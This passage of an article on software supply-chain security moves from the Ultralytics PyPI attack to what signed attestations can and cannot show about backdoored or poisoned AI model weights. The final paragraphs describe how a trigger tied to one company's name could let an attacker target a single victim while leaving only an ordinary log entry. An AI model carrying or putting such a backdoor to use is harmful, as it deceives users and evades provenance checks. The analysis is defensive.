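The head of Ultralytics said the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which had helped build that system, replied that the signing had worked correctly. Socket quoted him as saying that the attestations gave investigators a signed time and the exact version of the source code, which supported the cache theory. Both descriptions are understandable, because the attestations helped explain the attack but didn't keep the malicious code from users.

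The other two versions would have stood out to developers who record the attestations of the packages they use, as snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* describes.

### How far this helps with models

A valid signature from the expected signer rules out a change by a mirror or the hub after signing, but leaves the publisher's account, build system, employees and training data as possible sources. If the publisher also signed the weights when training ended, investigators who know the trigger can test that version. If that version doesn't respond to the trigger, someone probably altered the weights later. If it does, the cause lies in the training, and the publisher can search the training data for the trigger if it kept the data. That search is much harder when the trigger is a subject instead of a fixed phrase.

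Signatures also help with recalls. A publisher can announce the digests of the affected models, and companies that recorded what they installed can search for them. But the search misses quantized and fine-tuned copies unless their makers recorded which model they started from. The dates in the log are useful after an account theft but less so after data poisoning, because every model trained on the poisoned data is suspect, regardless of when the publisher signed it.

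A recall can begin only after someone notices the problem. StepSecurity reported the TanStack attack on the day it happened, and malicious packages often do something suspicious as soon as they run. But a backdoored model may behave normally for years if nobody uses the trigger.

With keyless signing, an attacker who uses the publisher's login to sign a different model for one victim leaves an extra entry in the log. The publisher has to compare the log with its list of planned releases to spot the extra entry, because an entry from a hijacked workflow can look normal.

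A backdoor lets an attacker target one victim without making a second model. The trigger could be the name of a particular company, so that the model misbehaves only when someone asks about that company. Every user would have the same file with the same digest, and the log would contain one ordinary entry.
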